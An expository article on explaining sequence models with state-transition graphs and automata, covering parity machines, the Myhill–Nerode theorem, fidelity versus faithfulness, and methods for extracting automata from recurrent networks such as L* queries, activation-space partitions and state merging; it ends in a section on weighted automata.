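# State-transition graphs and automata as explanations of sequence models

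## What is a state-transition explanation of a sequence model?

A sequence model reads or produces symbols, words or actions one after another. Examples include recurrent neural networks, which update a vector of numbers at each symbol; transformers, the architecture behind current language models; and agents that act step by step in an environment. A state-transition explanation summarises such a model as a graph. Each node is a state, a summary of the past that should be enough to predict what comes next. Each arrow shows which state follows which, on what input or with what probability.

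A reader may infer from a single state-transition diagram that it predicts the model's outputs, that its states exist inside the model, and that someone who has studied it understands the model. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### A machine with two states

The standard small example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s read so far in a string of 0s and 1s is even or odd. The machine that tracks it can be drawn as two circles labeled "even" and "odd". An arrow marked 1 leads from each circle to the other, and each circle has a loop marked 0. The machine starts at "even" because it has read no 1s yet, and zero is even.

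On the string 1011, the machine starts in "even", moves to "odd" at the first 1, stays there at the 0, returns to "even" at the next 1 and finishes in "odd". The string has three 1s, so the answer is correct. The path even, odd, odd, even, odd is the string's trace. The machine stores only one bit, not the string's length or the positions of the 1s. That bit is enough for the task, so the machine works for strings of any length.

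In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on short strings for this task, and the error of one network also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. They took this as a sign that the network had learned an algorithm, because strings that long do not lie between the training examples in any useful sense.

### Automata, Moore machines and Markov chains

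The parity machine is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of input symbols, a transition function δ that takes a state and a symbol and gives exactly one next state, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if the path from q₀ ends in F, and otherwise rejects it. Here Q is {even, odd}, Σ is {0, 1}, q₀ is "even" and F contains only "odd". (Some authors accept the even strings instead, which changes nothing of substance.)

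*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) shows how a machine that only accepts or rejects strings can describe a language model. The paper treats a transformer as a function from a string to a single output token, and hence as a family of languages, one for each token. The language of token *a* is the set of strings after which the transformer outputs *a*, so whether a string belongs to it is a yes-or-no question.

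A Moore machine attaches an output, which may be an action, to every state instead of an accept-or-reject label. For example, a thermostat with the states "heating" and "idle" is a Moore machine. The readings "cold" and "warm" determine the next state, and the state alone determines whether the boiler runs.

A Markov chain follows its arrows at random instead of according to an input, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Brandeis University's *CS114 Lect7 HMMs* (2014), a set of lecture slides, uses the weather as an example. If the first day is rainy with probability 0.2, and rain follows rain with probability 0.6, then the probability that the first four days are all rainy is 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.0432.

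In that example, anyone can see the state by looking out of the window. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the state can't be observed directly. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, base the HMM on an augmented Markov chain in which the states follow one another as before, but each also emits a visible symbol at random. Someone in a basement office who sees only whether colleagues arrive with umbrellas has to infer the weather, and will usually end up with probabilities over the states rather than one definite state.

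All four are drawn as circles and arrows, so a reader has to check what the labels on the arrows mean. In the parity machine, an arrow marked 1 means "if the next symbol is 1, go here". In a Markov chain, an arrow marked 0.6 means that the process follows it with probability 0.6. Weighted automata combine the two by putting numbers on input-driven transitions.

### When two histories belong to one state

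Defining a state as a sufficient summary of the past doesn't specify which pasts should share a state. The last symbol isn't enough to compute parity, because the strings 1 and 11 both end in 1 but need different answers. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed that two pasts can share a state exactly when every possible continuation gives the same answer after both.

If the machine accepts exactly one of *uz* and *vz*, where *z* is the same continuation appended to two histories *u* and *v*, then *z* is called a distinguishing extension. The two histories must then lead to different states, because reading *z* from the same state always gives the same result. If no such *z* exists, one state can serve for both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton for the task exists exactly when grouping all possible histories that can share a state produces finitely many classes, and the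 smallest such automaton has one state per class.

For parity, the strings 1 and 100 are in the same class because any continuation adds the same number of 1s to both, so their answers always agree. The strings 1 and 11 are in different classes because their answers differ even with the empty continuation. Parity therefore has two classes and needs an automaton with at least two states. For matching brackets, three closing brackets complete a string of three opening brackets but not a string of four, so each nesting depth needs its own class. Because there are infinitely many depths, no finite automaton can handle them all.

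The rule is hard to apply to a trained model because it covers every continuation, and an experimenter can test only finitely many. The model's predictions after two histories may match on all the tested continuations but differ on a longer one. A graph that merges such histories will give wrong predictions on the longer continuation, which is called abstraction error.

A network may also keep separate states for histories that the rule would merge. In one experiment, van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent layer of 100 units on all strings of up to ten symbols, and made a graph by treating activation vectors as one state when they lay very close together. During training the graph first grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each string, and then states began to merge. All 103,460 pairs of representations that merged agreed on every possible future output, as the Myhill–Nerode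 rule requires. But many pairs that could have merged did not, so the final graph had far more than two states. Minimisation, which merges all states that give the same outputs for every future input, reduced it to the two-state parity machine. Both graphs are correct, but the larger one also records distinctions among the network's activations that never affect an answer.

### What the nodes can stand for

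A graph may summarise only the model's input-output behaviour. To build one, a researcher feeds strings to the model, records its outputs and looks for an automaton that produces the same outputs. The nodes then represent classes of input histories and do not show how the model stores information.

When the graph summarises internal activations, each node represents a region of the network's activation space, and each arrow shows which region the activation vector moves to when the network reads the next symbol. Extraction algorithms differ mainly in how they divide the space into regions. Such a graph is at least a candidate description of the network's mechanism, though a region that looks like a distinct cluster may play no part in producing the output.

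A state-transition graph can also be built from logged actions in an environment. For example, a coding agent's log might contain the entries "open file", "edit" and "run tests". Counting how often one entry follows another gives a Markov chain that will probably look sensible. Its transition probabilities depend on both the agent and its tasks, so if the same agent is given harder bugs, it will go from "run tests" back to "edit" more often. The chain also uses the same "run tests" node for an agent on its first attempt and one that has failed ten times, although the two may well do different things next.

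### Fidelity to behaviour and faithfulness to mechanism

Behavioural fidelity is how often, or how closely, the graph's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. If *M(w)* is the model's output on string *w*, *A(w)* is the graph's, and *D* is the distribution the tester draws strings from, the simplest measure is the probability that *A(w)* = *M(w)*. This probability means little unless *D* is stated. For example, if a network computes parity perfectly, a one-state graph that always answers "even" agrees with it half the time on random strings and every time on strings of 0s.

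A graph is faithful to the model's mechanism if its states and transitions correspond to the model's internal computations. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change something in the network and check whether the effects match what the graph implies.

Papers often use "faithfulness" for both. For explanations that can simulate the model's output, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness as approximation performance, a form of behavioural fidelity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate activations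 the explanation gives closely match the model's at each layer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction. A paper that reports a "faithful" explanation may therefore have tested only outputs.

Matching layer by layer suits a description of a single pass through a network. The steps of a state graph are symbols, and for these Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give a more fitting condition. A recurrent layer implements an automaton if some map *g* assigns each of the layer's internal states *H* to a state of the automaton, covers all the automaton's states, and satisfies

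g(next(H, x)) = δ(g(H), x)

for every *H* and every symbol *x*. In words: let the network take its step and then look up the node, or look up the node and then follow the arrow, and the result is the same.

Real networks will seldom meet such a condition exactly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information and must deviate from that reasoning on some inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. Reporting a degree of faithfulness requires choosing how to measure similarity between the explanation's states and the network's, which interventions to try, and how to combine the scores.

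### Parity networks that the same automaton fits

Grazzi and colleagues describe a network for parity so small that its whole state is one number, *h*, which starts at 0. A 0 in the input leaves *h* alone. A 1 replaces it with 1 − *h*. The unit flips at each 1, and its value is the answer. They also describe a running counter, which adds each symbol to a total and reports whether the total is odd. On the string 1011 the two go through these values:

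| Read so far | Node in the diagram | Flipping unit | Running counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | even | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | odd | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | even | 0 | 2 |
| 1011 | odd | 1 | 3 |

The flipping unit effectively implements the diagram, with 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". If we change its value after 101 from 0 to 1, the last symbol flips it back to 0, just as that symbol would move the machine to "even" if we had set the machine to "odd" by hand.

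The running counter stores numbers that the diagram lacks, but it still satisfies the condition above if *g* sends even totals to "even" and odd totals to "odd". The diagram is a true but coarse description of the counter, and it doesn't show that a counter with finite precision eventually fails on long strings. This happens because the total may need log₂(*t* + 1) bits after *t* symbols.

A network that counts all the 1s at the end works differently. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer for parity by setting its weights by hand. It processes the whole string at once, with a start marker in front, so 1011 gives five positions, numbered from 0. In the first layer, an attention head averages over all five and obtains 3/5, the number of 1s divided by the number of positions. The network uses this value to mark position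 3, whose number equals the count of 1s. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between the two heads shows that the marked position is odd.

Chiang and Cholak proved that the construction works for strings of any length, and their implementation made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The construction's position codes depend on the length of the input, but *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes that dependence with a three-layer version.

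The two-state automaton gives the same answer as this transformer on every string, so its behavioural fidelity is perfect, but it is wrong about how the transformer works. The transformer doesn't compute the parity of 101 on the way to the parity of 1011, so there is no value to overwrite between the third and fourth symbols. Its answer depends instead on the count of 1s. Changing 3/5 to 2/5 throughout the first layer makes the network mark position 2 and answer "even", but the automaton's diagram has no node for a count of two.

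If the transformer runs on 1, then 10, then 101, then 1011, its answers follow the path through the diagram, so the states do reappear. But each run starts from scratch, and the run on 1011 doesn't use the answer for 101. An arrow from the node for 101 to the node for 1011 would represent a step that the network never takes.

Hand-built networks prove only that such a gap is possible. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found a similar gap in language models trained or fine-tuned to track permutations, a harder task related to parity. The models learned one of two mechanisms. One composes stretches of the sequence in parallel across layers, and the other first computes a parity heuristic and then works out the rest. Models with the first mechanism tended to generalise better, so the difference matters even when both kinds give the right answers on the tested strings. Solutions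 that avoid the step-by-step update are called shortcuts.

### Why people want such graphs

Many explanation methods explain one prediction at a time. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour near a single input. A state graph describes the model's behaviour on every string over its alphabet, including untested strings. This makes it more useful but also easier to refute, since one counterexample, an input on which the graph and model disagree, shows that they are not equivalent.

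A graph also shows order and memory. A list of the symbols that mattered most for the answer on 1011 would include the three 1s but wouldn't show that each reverses the effect of the one before. The two arrows marked 1 show this, and the number of nodes shows how much information about the past the task requires. It is less certain how well this applies to larger models. Van Rossem and Saxe caution that an automaton may give incomplete information about recurrent networks on more complex or continuous data, and that it applies less clearly to transformers, which lack the recurrent update that sends one state to the next.

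Finally, a program can check the properties of a finite graph. It can search for a path from the start to a node that the designer wants to rule out. It can also decide whether two automata are equivalent, because if automata with *m* and *n* states differ, they differ on some string shorter than *m* + *n* symbols. No comparable test exists for two large networks. These results apply only to the graph, however. Even if no path leads to the forbidden node, the network can still produce the forbidden output on an input where it behaves differently from the graph.

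## How is an automaton extracted from a recurrent network?

A recurrent network is already a kind of state machine. It starts from a fixed activation vector, and an update rule maps the current vector and the next symbol to exactly one next vector, just as an automaton's transition function does with states. For yes-or-no tasks, a classifier reads the last vector and accepts or rejects the string. But the vector may hold hundreds of real numbers, and the network may never produce the same vector twice, so a graph with one node per vector could be as large as the set of strings. Extraction means finding a finite machine, preferably a small one, that does the same job.

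Researchers have been extracting automata from recurrent networks since the early 1990s. Some divide the activation space into regions and use the regions as states. Others query the network and build an automaton from its outputs, and others arrange sample strings in a tree and merge its nodes. Many tested their methods on the Tomita grammars, seven languages over two symbols that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. Grammar 4, for example, contains every string without three 0s in a row, and grammar 5 contains every string with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. None of the seven needs more than five states, so it is easy to compare an extracted automaton with the correct one.

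### Cutting the activation space into regions

Omlin and Giles published a widely used version of the region method in 1996. They divided the range of each number in the activation vector into *q* equal intervals. With two intervals per number, a vector of 8 numbers can fall into 2⁸ = 256 boxes. The procedure then explores them:

1. The box that contains the network's starting vector becomes the start state.
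2. From that vector, the network reads each symbol of the alphabet in turn. Each new vector lands in some box, and the procedure draws an arrow to it.
3. A box reached for the first time becomes a new state. It accepts or rejects as the network does on the vector that reached it, and step 2 repeats from that vector.
4. When no arrow leads to a new box, the procedure stops and minimises the graph.

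In the one-number parity network described earlier, the value *h* flips between 0 and 1 whenever the network reads a 1. If the range of *h* is split into two intervals, *h* = 0 falls in the lower interval and *h* = 1 in the upper. Reading a 1 moves the network to the other interval, and reading a 0 keeps it in the same one, so the extracted automaton is the two-state parity machine.

One source of abstraction error is that a single vector represents each box. If two vectors in the same box would move to different boxes on the same symbol, the graph records only the move of the one that arrived first. Smaller boxes make this less likely, but dividing each of *d* values into *q* intervals gives *qᵈ* boxes. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of 8 hidden values. With 100 values, even two intervals each give about 10³⁰ boxes.

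Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the grid with two intervals on networks that had learned languages needing only ten states. After 1,000 seconds the exploration hadn't finished, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states. They were missing so many arrows that they gave an answer on almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. When they did give answers, these often agreed with the network's more than 99% of the time. The grid may capture the network's states well, or nearly every vector the procedure visited may have had its own box, in which case agreement on those strings isn't evidence that the grid groups vectors correctly.

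Clustering is an alternative to the grid. The researcher runs the network on a sample of strings, collects the activation vectors, and uses k-means to sort them into *k* groups of nearby vectors. Each group becomes a state, and its arrows follow the most frequent moves between groups. The graph stays small, but the researcher has to choose *k* in advance, and the method assumes that vectors that lead to the same later behavior lie close together.

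Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested that assumption on five kinds of network. They trained each kind to 100% accuracy on training strings from each Tomita grammar, with ten random starting vectors, and extracted an automaton for every *k* from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per kind of network and grammar. Every kind yielded the correct automaton at least sometimes on the easier grammars, but only two did on grammar 5 and on grammar 6, which requires the numbers of 0s and 1s to differ by a multiple of three. These were the second-order network, which has a separate weight matrix for each input symbol, much as an automaton has a separate set of arrows for each symbol, and a network that approximates it.

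Clustering failed to extract either grammar from LSTMs and GRUs, which were then the most common recurrent networks. These networks use gates to control what they keep from step to step. In both languages, changing any one symbol of a valid string makes it invalid, so the network has to keep track of every symbol. Wang and colleagues suggested that distance alone may not separate the states of gated networks, even though the gates can tell them apart. If so, the clustering caused the failure. That seems at least partly right, because Weiss and colleagues recovered both grammars from GRUs by querying them.

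### Learning an automaton from queries

The query method uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* requires only a teacher, which is anything that can answer two kinds of question about a language, so it doesn't need access to activations. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

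L\* stores the answers in a table. Each row stands for a history, each column stands for an ending, and each entry records whether the history followed by the ending belongs to the language. Two histories with different rows need different states, because the ending on which they differ is a distinguishing extension in the Myhill–Nerode sense. Histories with equal rows share a state unless a column added later separates them.

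Take Tomita's grammar 4, "no three 0s in a row", as an example. The table starts with one row, for the empty history, and one column, for the empty ending. The empty string belongs to the language. To find the transitions, L\* queries 0 and 1, which also belong, so their rows match the first. The first guess is therefore a single accepting state with a loop for each symbol, which accepts every string. The teacher returns the counterexample 000.

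Versions of L\* differ in how they use a counterexample. A simple version adds every ending of the counterexample as a column, here 0, 00 and 000. The table below omits 000 because every string that ends in it is outside the language, so that column can't distinguish any histories. The row for the history 0 now differs from the others, so 0 becomes a state and L\* queries its successors, which leads to 00 and then to 000.

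| History | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The histories 1, 01 and 001 all have the same row as the empty history, because a 1 ends the run of 0s. The histories 0000 and 0001 have the same row as 000, because no continuation can make a string valid once it contains three 0s in a row. Every arrow now has a target, and the second guess has four states. Three of them correspond to the number of 0s at the end of the string (none, one or two), and the fourth is a dead end for strings that have broken the rule. This guess is correct, so the extraction ends.

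### A trained network as the teacher

A network can easily answer a membership query by reading the string and accepting or rejecting it. Equivalence queries are hard because an experimenter can test only finitely many strings. One option is to draw random strings and compare the network's answers with those of the proposed automaton. This test can carry a statistical guarantee, but it finds rare disagreements slowly.

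Weiss and colleagues instead built a second automaton to compare with the guess. They explored the network's activations as Omlin and Giles did, but started with a very coarse partition and refined it only when necessary. When the two automata disagree on a string, at least one is wrong about the network, and running the network on that string shows which.

Suppose that L\* has proposed the four-state automaton above and that the partition puts the network's vectors after 0 and after 00 into one region. The method runs both machines in step and finds that this region is paired with two states of the guess, the states for one and two trailing 0s. Since L\* proposes only minimal automata, some ending must separate those states. Here the ending 0 does, because the guess accepts 00 and rejects 000. The method then runs both strings through the network. If the network also accepts 00 and rejects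 000, the guess is right about both strings and the region is too coarse, so a classifier called a support vector machine splits it in two. Otherwise, the guess is wrong on at least one of the strings, and the method returns that string to L\* as a counterexample.

Every counterexample found this way is real, because the network has classified it. Each ordinary split adds one region, however long the activation vector is. The method can stop too soon, since a one-region partition and a one-state guess can agree while both are wrong. Two precautions make this less likely. The user supplies one accepted and one rejected string, which the method checks against every guess, and the first split cuts the space along about ten dimensions at once. The method also returns the shortest counterexample available, because long ones made the automata larger without making them more accurate on other strings.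 Still, Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the guess and the partition doesn't guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

### Results on small languages and on brackets

The method extracted the correct automaton from each of seven GRUs, one for each Tomita grammar they had learned, in under two seconds per network. Weiss and colleagues then ran a harder test. They generated nine random languages whose smallest automata had ten states over a three-letter alphabet, trained a GRU on each, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8% at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols, although no training string was longer than 26. The group that contained the 155-state automaton scored about as well as the others, so the agreement figure can't be used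 to tell which automata a person could read.

In a larger set of 54 such runs, which included LSTMs and five-state languages, 36 produced an automaton that recognized exactly the language the network was meant to learn. One run stopped too early, accepting a two-state automaton for a network whose target language needed five states, and the average agreement in its group of three runs fell to about 93%.

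The comparison with random sampling used balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. No finite automaton covers every nesting depth, so the comparison measured how far each search got in 400 seconds. The networks, one GRU and one LSTM, correctly classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings, which had parentheses nested up to 11 deep.

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
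|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | refined partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | refined partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

With the partition, L\* received the counterexamples (()), then ((())), and so on, and each one let it handle one more level of nesting. Random sampling rarely produces such strings. Only one of the 614,656 possible four-symbol strings over the 28-symbol alphabet is (()), and the sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length before moving to the next. The automata extracted with random search handled only two or three levels, but still agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. K-means extraction with up to 100 clusters also did worse than the partition, and its best automata only roughly resembled the language to depth three.

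### The email classifier that accepted "25.net"

Near the end of the extraction from the GRU trained on brackets, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next automaton began to capture the network's mistakes, and it no longer described balanced brackets up to any fixed nesting depth.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Extraction took 1.6 seconds to find that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and later found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied.

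A second case shows why an extracted automaton has to be checked against the network and not just the task. Another LSTM learned strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them, and it too scored 100% on its test set. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the exact automaton for that language. An experimenter who wanted to confirm that the network had learned its task could have stopped there. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which the automaton correctly rejects as outside the language, so the automaton did not describe the network.

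However, the email extraction failed to describe the network well. After 178 seconds L\* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to random, and the next refinement ran out of time. The experimenters suspected that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned, but the poor result could also be due to the unfinished search. Part of the problem is that L\* has no tolerance for noise. It requires the automaton to reproduce every odd exception in the network's behaviour, which makes the table larger. The digit network also led to a large automaton, with 118 states when time ran out, but it agreed with the network on all the training strings and on at least 99.9% of random strings at each length tested.

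### Merging the nodes of a tree

L\* selects strings as it runs and needs an answer to each equivalence query. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, worked from a fixed sample of strings. Their method first builds a prefix tree from the sample, with one node for each distinct prefix. Each node stores the network's output and activation vector for that prefix. The tree reproduces the network's outputs on the sample but rejects all other strings.

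The method then merges two nodes when the network gives the same answer at both and their activation vectors point in nearly the same direction. For vectors *h₁* and *h₂* the second condition is

cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ,

where κ is a small number, 0.01 in most of the experiments. The merged node keeps the arrows of both, and a final step minimises the result.

Merging lets the automaton handle strings that the sample lacks. For the language without 000, a sample of only 001, 01 and 10 gives a tree with seven nodes: the empty history, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 001. If the network has learned the language well, its vectors after 1, 01 and 001 may nearly coincide with its starting vector, since the same continuations are allowed after all four histories. The vector after 10 may likewise coincide with the one after 0. Merging these nodes leaves three, and every arrow marked 1 now leads back to the start.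 This is the correct automaton, with three states rather than four because Merrill and Tsilivis treat a missing arrow as a rejection and don't draw the dead end.

The extracted automaton depends heavily on κ. For Tomita's grammar 2, which consists of repetitions of a two-symbol pattern, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many duplicate states, which minimisation removed. To see why such a strict value works, suppose training has pushed all of the network's 100 activations close to +1 or −1. Two such vectors that differ in one sign have a cosine of about 0.98, so a cosine threshold of 0.99 merges only vectors with the same pattern of signs. Real networks come close to this condition but do not quite meet it.

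With 300 sample strings of length 10, the method found the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in all five repetitions. For grammar 7, it agreed with the network on 99.6% of test strings on average and found the correct automaton in three of five repetitions. A k-means baseline with 20 clusters matched it on the first six grammars but fell to 57% on the seventh. The baseline's success on grammars 5 and 6 seems to conflict with the failures that Wang and colleagues reported for most networks on those grammars. However, Merrill and Tsilivis trained their network differently, using 100,000 strings per language and giving it the right answer after every symbol. This probably leads to tidier clusters than giving the answer only at the end.

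They also found that the extracted graph keeps changing after the network's accuracy stops improving. Their networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), and they continued training for about 20 more. For grammar 6, they needed far fewer sample strings to extract a correct automaton at epoch 20 than at epoch 2, although the network had perfect accuracy at both points. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall during training, with some sudden jumps upward. This trend wasn't clear for grammar 7.

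Merrill and Tsilivis read this as the network compressing its state space, much like the merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed in parity networks. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that continued training increases the size of the weights, which pushes the activations toward their extreme values, but they call this explanation speculative. The finding means that two versions of a network can give identical answers on every test string and still yield graphs of different sizes before minimisation.

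### Networks trained to have few states

Another approach is to build the states into the network before training. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, added *k* learnable vectors called centroids to a recurrent network. At each step, the ordinary update first produces a vector *u*. The network then computes a weight for each centroid *sᵢ*,

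αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ),

and replaces *u* with the weighted average of the centroids. The number τ is called the temperature. The lower it is, the more weight goes to the single best-matching centroid, and in the limit the network jumps from one centroid to another. For networks without a separate memory, such as GRUs, the authors proved that its behaviour in that limit is the behaviour of a deterministic finite automaton.

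Extraction then needs no clustering. The researcher runs the network on sample strings, records the best-matching centroid at each step, and keeps the most frequent transition for each centroid and symbol. With 50 centroids available, this gave the correct minimal automaton for Tomita grammars 1 to 4 and 7, and the network used only as many centroids as the automaton has states. The experimenters didn't try the modified network on grammars 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU didn't reach 100% training accuracy on them within an hour. Clustering had the most trouble with those two grammars, so leaving them out somewhat favors the new method. The method also explains only networks built in this way. Researchers have extracted state machines from game-playing policies with a related technique that forces a network's memory into a few discrete values.

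The experiments on brackets show that such a graph can omit information the network relies on. An LSTM has a hidden state and a separate memory called the cell state, and the centroids constrained only the hidden state. After training on brackets nested up to five deep, a modified LSTM made errors on 2% of test strings with nesting depth 20 and up to 1,000 symbols, compared with 54% for an ordinary LSTM. The modified LSTM's hidden state mostly used two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, while the cell state counted the open brackets. A graph of the centroids would therefore have two nodes and omit the count.

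### Does the observer create the machine?

All of these methods return a finite machine if they return anything, so their results need careful interpretation. In "Fool's Gold" (1994), John Kolen argued that extraction can produce finite-state descriptions of systems that have no finite set of states. Small differences between activation vectors can grow over time, so vectors that start in one region may end up far apart. The person extracting the machine sees only which region each vector falls in, so the states in the diagram may come from the choice of regions. Kolen and Jordan Pollack made a broader claim, which they called the observer's paradox, that changing how one observes a system can change how many states it appears to have and even which class of grammar seems necessary to describe it.

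A simple system, which is not one of theirs, shows the effect. A dial starts at zero, and each symbol turns it by (3 − √5)/2 of a full circle, or about 0.382. The system accepts when the dial is in the first half of the circle and rejects when it is in the second. A recurrent unit that rotates a two-number vector would do this. Applying the Omlin–Giles exploration with three different partitions of the circle gives three different machines:

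| Equal regions | States in the extracted machine | First wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | after 2 symbols |
| 4 | 3 | after 4 symbols |
| 8 | 8 | after 21 symbols |

No finite automaton can match the dial exactly, so none of these state counts is a property of the dial itself. A finite automaton that reads the same symbol repeatedly must eventually cycle through the same outputs. The dial's outputs never do, because each turn is an irrational fraction of the circle. Even so, the eight-state machine would pass any test on strings of up to 20 symbols.

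Casey addressed this kind of worry in 1996 by proving a theorem about networks that carry out a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that they still give the right answers when a little noise disturbs the activation vector at every step. Such a network must organise its activation space to match the minimal automaton for the computation, with separate regions for separate states. These regions exist independently of the observer. The dial doesn't meet the robustness condition, because small errors in its position add up until it gives wrong answers. The one-number parity network doesn't meet it either, because replacing *h* with 1 − *h* carries every error into the next step at full size. A version that rounded *h* to 0 or 1 after each step would meet the condition.

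The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network is robust or that a given partition has the right regions. Wang and colleagues' comparison of network types provides some experimental evidence on the second point. They found that the random choice of starting vector affected the quality of the extracted automata when *k* was small, and that the effect faded as *k* grew. This suggests that good automata can be extracted from well-trained networks on small grammars despite sensitivity to the starting vector, but answering Kolen's objection would require a broader claim.

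L\* guards against spurious states in a different way. Weiss and colleagues point out that concrete inputs to the network justify every separate state in their final automaton. L\* separates two histories only when it has found an ending after which the network accepts one and rejects the other. The partition helps to find counterexamples, but a badly placed boundary can't add a state. Applied to the dial, L\* would not report three states just because someone had cut the circle into quarters. No finite automaton describes the dial, so L\* should keep adding states without end, and it would do so if the search for counterexamples were thorough enough.

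This protects against states that the network's behaviour doesn't support, but not against missing states. L\* treats two histories as the same state if no ending tried so far has separated them, so it can merge states that should be distinct, as in the two-state automaton for a five-state language. The protection also concerns only the network's answers, which don't reveal where in the activation space it separates two histories or how many versions of each state it keeps. Inferring that the states of an L\* automaton correspond to separate regions inside the network also requires Casey's condition. An experimenter can look for evidence that this condition holds by adding small amounts of noise to the activation vector at each step and checking whether the answers stay the same on long strings.

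## What happens when outputs are probabilities and inputs are natural language?

A network that sorts news headlines by topic outputs a probability for each topic and reads a vocabulary of many thousands of words. Deterministic automata are poorly suited to both. An accepting state can't express "70% health, 20% business", and L\*, which has to try every symbol after the histories in its table, can't finish in reasonable time with 20,000 symbols. For such networks, researchers have mostly used weighted automata, which put numbers on the arrows, and have accepted automata that only approximately match the network.

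### A machine made of matrices

A weighted automaton with *n* states consists of an initial vector *I* with *n* entries, an *n* × *n* matrix *E* for each symbol, and a final vector *F* with *n* entries. Its value on the string w₁w₂…wₖ is

I · E(w₁) · E(w₂) · … · E(wₖ) · F.

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of a symbol's matrix is the weight of the arrow from state *i* to state *j* on that symbol. The machine stores a row of *n* numbers, which usually doesn't pick out one definite state. Each new symbol's matrix updates the row, and after the last symbol *F* turns the row into an output.

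Take a toy classifier of film reviews with two states, "favourable" and "unfavourable", and these weights:

| From | "not", to favourable | "not", to unfavourable | "good", to favourable | "good", to unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| unfavourable | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The initial vector is (0.5, 0.5). The final vector has the entries 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of a positive label in the two states. The value of "not good" takes three steps:

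- (0.5, 0.5) · E(not) = (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = (0.3, 0.7)
- (0.3, 0.7) · E(good) = (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7, 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) = (0.76, 0.24)
- (0.76, 0.24) · F = 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.708

The machine classifies "not good" as probably positive. After "not", its two numbers encode that the text so far leans unfavourable, but not that the following adjective should be negated, so "good" outweighs the effect of "not".

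If every row of every matrix contains a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the weighted automaton moves exactly as a DFA does. Hidden Markov models are also a special case, with non-negative weights. The general definition allows any real numbers as weights.

### Comparing predicted probabilities

Counting matching labels is a crude test of such a machine. Suppose that a network gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the automaton gives it 0.6. The labels agree, although the network is far more certain. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, registers the difference. Imagine someone who expects the automaton's distribution *q* while the outcomes really follow the network's distribution *p*. KL divergence is the extra surprise this person experiences on average, compared with someone who expects *p*:

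KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) / q(x)).

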